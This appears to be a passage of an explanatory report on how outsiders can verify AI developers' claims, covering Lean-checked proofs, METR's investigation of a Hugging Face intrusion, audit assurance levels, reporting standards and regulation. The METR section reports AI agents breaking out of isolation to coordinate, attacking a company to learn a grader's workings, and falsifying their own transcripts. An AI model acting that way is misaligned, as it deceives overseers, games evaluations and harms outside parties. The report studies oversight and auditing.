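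Lean checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the one announced. For example, the unproved Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean but forgot to require that the second number be prime, the statement would be trivial, because every such number is 2 plus a whole number, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A mathematician therefore still has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. Readers must check everything in the October manuscripts that have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that those manuscripts could contain errors.

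A valid proof doesn't show who or what found it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean files, while the mathematical arguments came from the model. That may be accurate, but the Lean files would look the same if a mathematician had supplied the main idea.

A proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Astra solved every problem if OpenAI tried only those ten, but if OpenAI tried 500 at that price, Astra solved 2%, at a cost of up to $100,000 per solution. The same uncertainty applies to the 722 manuscripts. First Proof was better in this respect, because outside mathematicians chose its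 ten problems and OpenAI ran its model on all of them.

### METR and the logs of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun what happened. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal research model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. It let outsiders examine the logs.

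Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

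The investigators received two main records: a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would find mostly attackers, so the investigators could not use the results to estimate what share of the agents had joined in. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already provided.

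METR then checked the transcripts against the board by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts were missing small pieces, so the set captured a little over 90% of what the agents had done there. These percentages are detection probabilities, like the share of storms that spotters report. The test would not reveal activity that left no trace in either record, and METR knew that some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

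Both records came from OpenAI, and METR could not search the company's systems itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. Many of the agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and some looked for ways to falsify them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot, but acknowledged that a good enough forgery might leave no sign. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had obtained permissions that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the copy in any important way but could not rule it out.

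The text was far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR checked what it could by hand but says it can't exclude the possibility that they lied. The number of agents on the board is therefore more reliable than the account of why they acted, which depends more on AI-written summaries.

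The agreement with OpenAI also did not allow the investigators to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover root causes and whether the planned remedies would address them, and could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let METR publish only 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in METR's private report. But METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's November report on Anthropic also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but those redactions removed far more of the key evidence. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It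 also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Reporting standards

An easier remedy is to have developers describe their tests fully enough for a reader to judge them. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain what threat a test represents, how they built and marked it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's best performance, and how well people do on the same tasks. Without a human score for comparison, a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% on a laboratory quiz is alarming.

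In the same year, Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, a similar standard for describing the evaluators. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Readers of such reports can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough evaluation by independent experts.

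For the 26% figure, comparable details would include the rating model's instructions, the unit of work and how often the model agreed with human raters. A developer can report all of these details falsely, so these standards don't verify the claim, but they make it specific enough for someone with access to refute.

### What more access would allow an auditor to conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how much an auditor can see and for how long. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model requests and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see everything, including the numbers the model learned in training.

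| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The model has abilities that need better elicitation; the company's statements are false |
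| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its rules for this release | There are problems in areas nobody sampled, or hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Someone has compromised the monitoring equipment |
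| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident hardware and logs, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Someone has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

The lower levels are designed mainly to catch mistakes, and only the upper two to catch serious deception. At AAL-1 the auditor still takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2 an auditor could re-rate a sample of Anthropic's research tasks, but would have to assume that the company had not hidden unfavorable ones.

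An auditor can also draw a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about one of its models. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its public products would not have examined that model. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had a similar limit, since both documents covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

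The proposal recommends that all frontier developers (those whose models are within a year of the best) reach AAL-1, and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. The AAL-1 figure may be too low for complicated cases, because METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days on a single incident. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible with existing technology.

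Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, and those organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's case for auditing. It is less of a reason to doubt the paper's lists of what each level would miss, since those lists weaken the case for buying audits.

### Confidentiality, payment and control of the report

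Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If METR is right that AI is speeding up AI research, instructions for using AI to do this well would help rivals and might also make the race between developers more dangerous. Access can also be a security risk, since an auditor who can examine a model closely may be able to leak it. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Much of the evidence also needs expert interpretation, and the people who know a system best usually work for its developer.

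These reasons justify restricting who sees the evidence, but they don't require the developer to be the only judge of it. Companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Someone auditing an AI developer could work on its premises, in a secure system that stops her from copying anything out and stops the developer from watching her tests.

Companies sometimes decide that disclosure is worth the drawbacks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports an internal measure of its models' progress, while acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability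 that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

Outsiders can't reproduce those figures without OpenAI's models and test text. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total score of 200, where lower is better. A model that divides the page into 250 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 200 scores 1.00 and looks worse. Thezvi adds that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from later training, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

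Critics of private evaluation worry most about the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate each contract separately, seldom publish the terms and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can invite another. Payment creates a further conflict of interest, as it did for financial auditors and for pollution auditors in Gujarat. At AAL-3, the proposal would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes one pressure, but an evaluator who depends on invitations still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Air-crash investigators in the United States don't have this problem because the law lets them demand records without the airline's consent.

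Control over the report matters most when the findings are bad. Suppose half of all assessments find serious problems, and companies block a quarter of those reports but none of the favourable ones. Of every 100 assessments, the public sees 50 favourable reports and about 38 unfavourable ones, so the share with serious problems appears to be 43% instead of 50%. A rule that evaluators must disclose every assessment and redaction would let readers see how much was missing, even if the secrets stayed private.

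### Which rules require verification

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing new models, but it does not require them to involve any.

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, although the EU law behind the code is binding. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers intentional misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover them only in part.

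On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord therefore calls for some verification, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators would give outsiders the deepest access to a company. The evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the automation index. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as a plan that the company had reiterated, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to match it. Such evaluators could verify the disclosed 26% figure if they could choose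 which tasks to rate again and publish the result without the company's consent. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic granted extensive access but kept the right to decide how much of the evidence the public would see.
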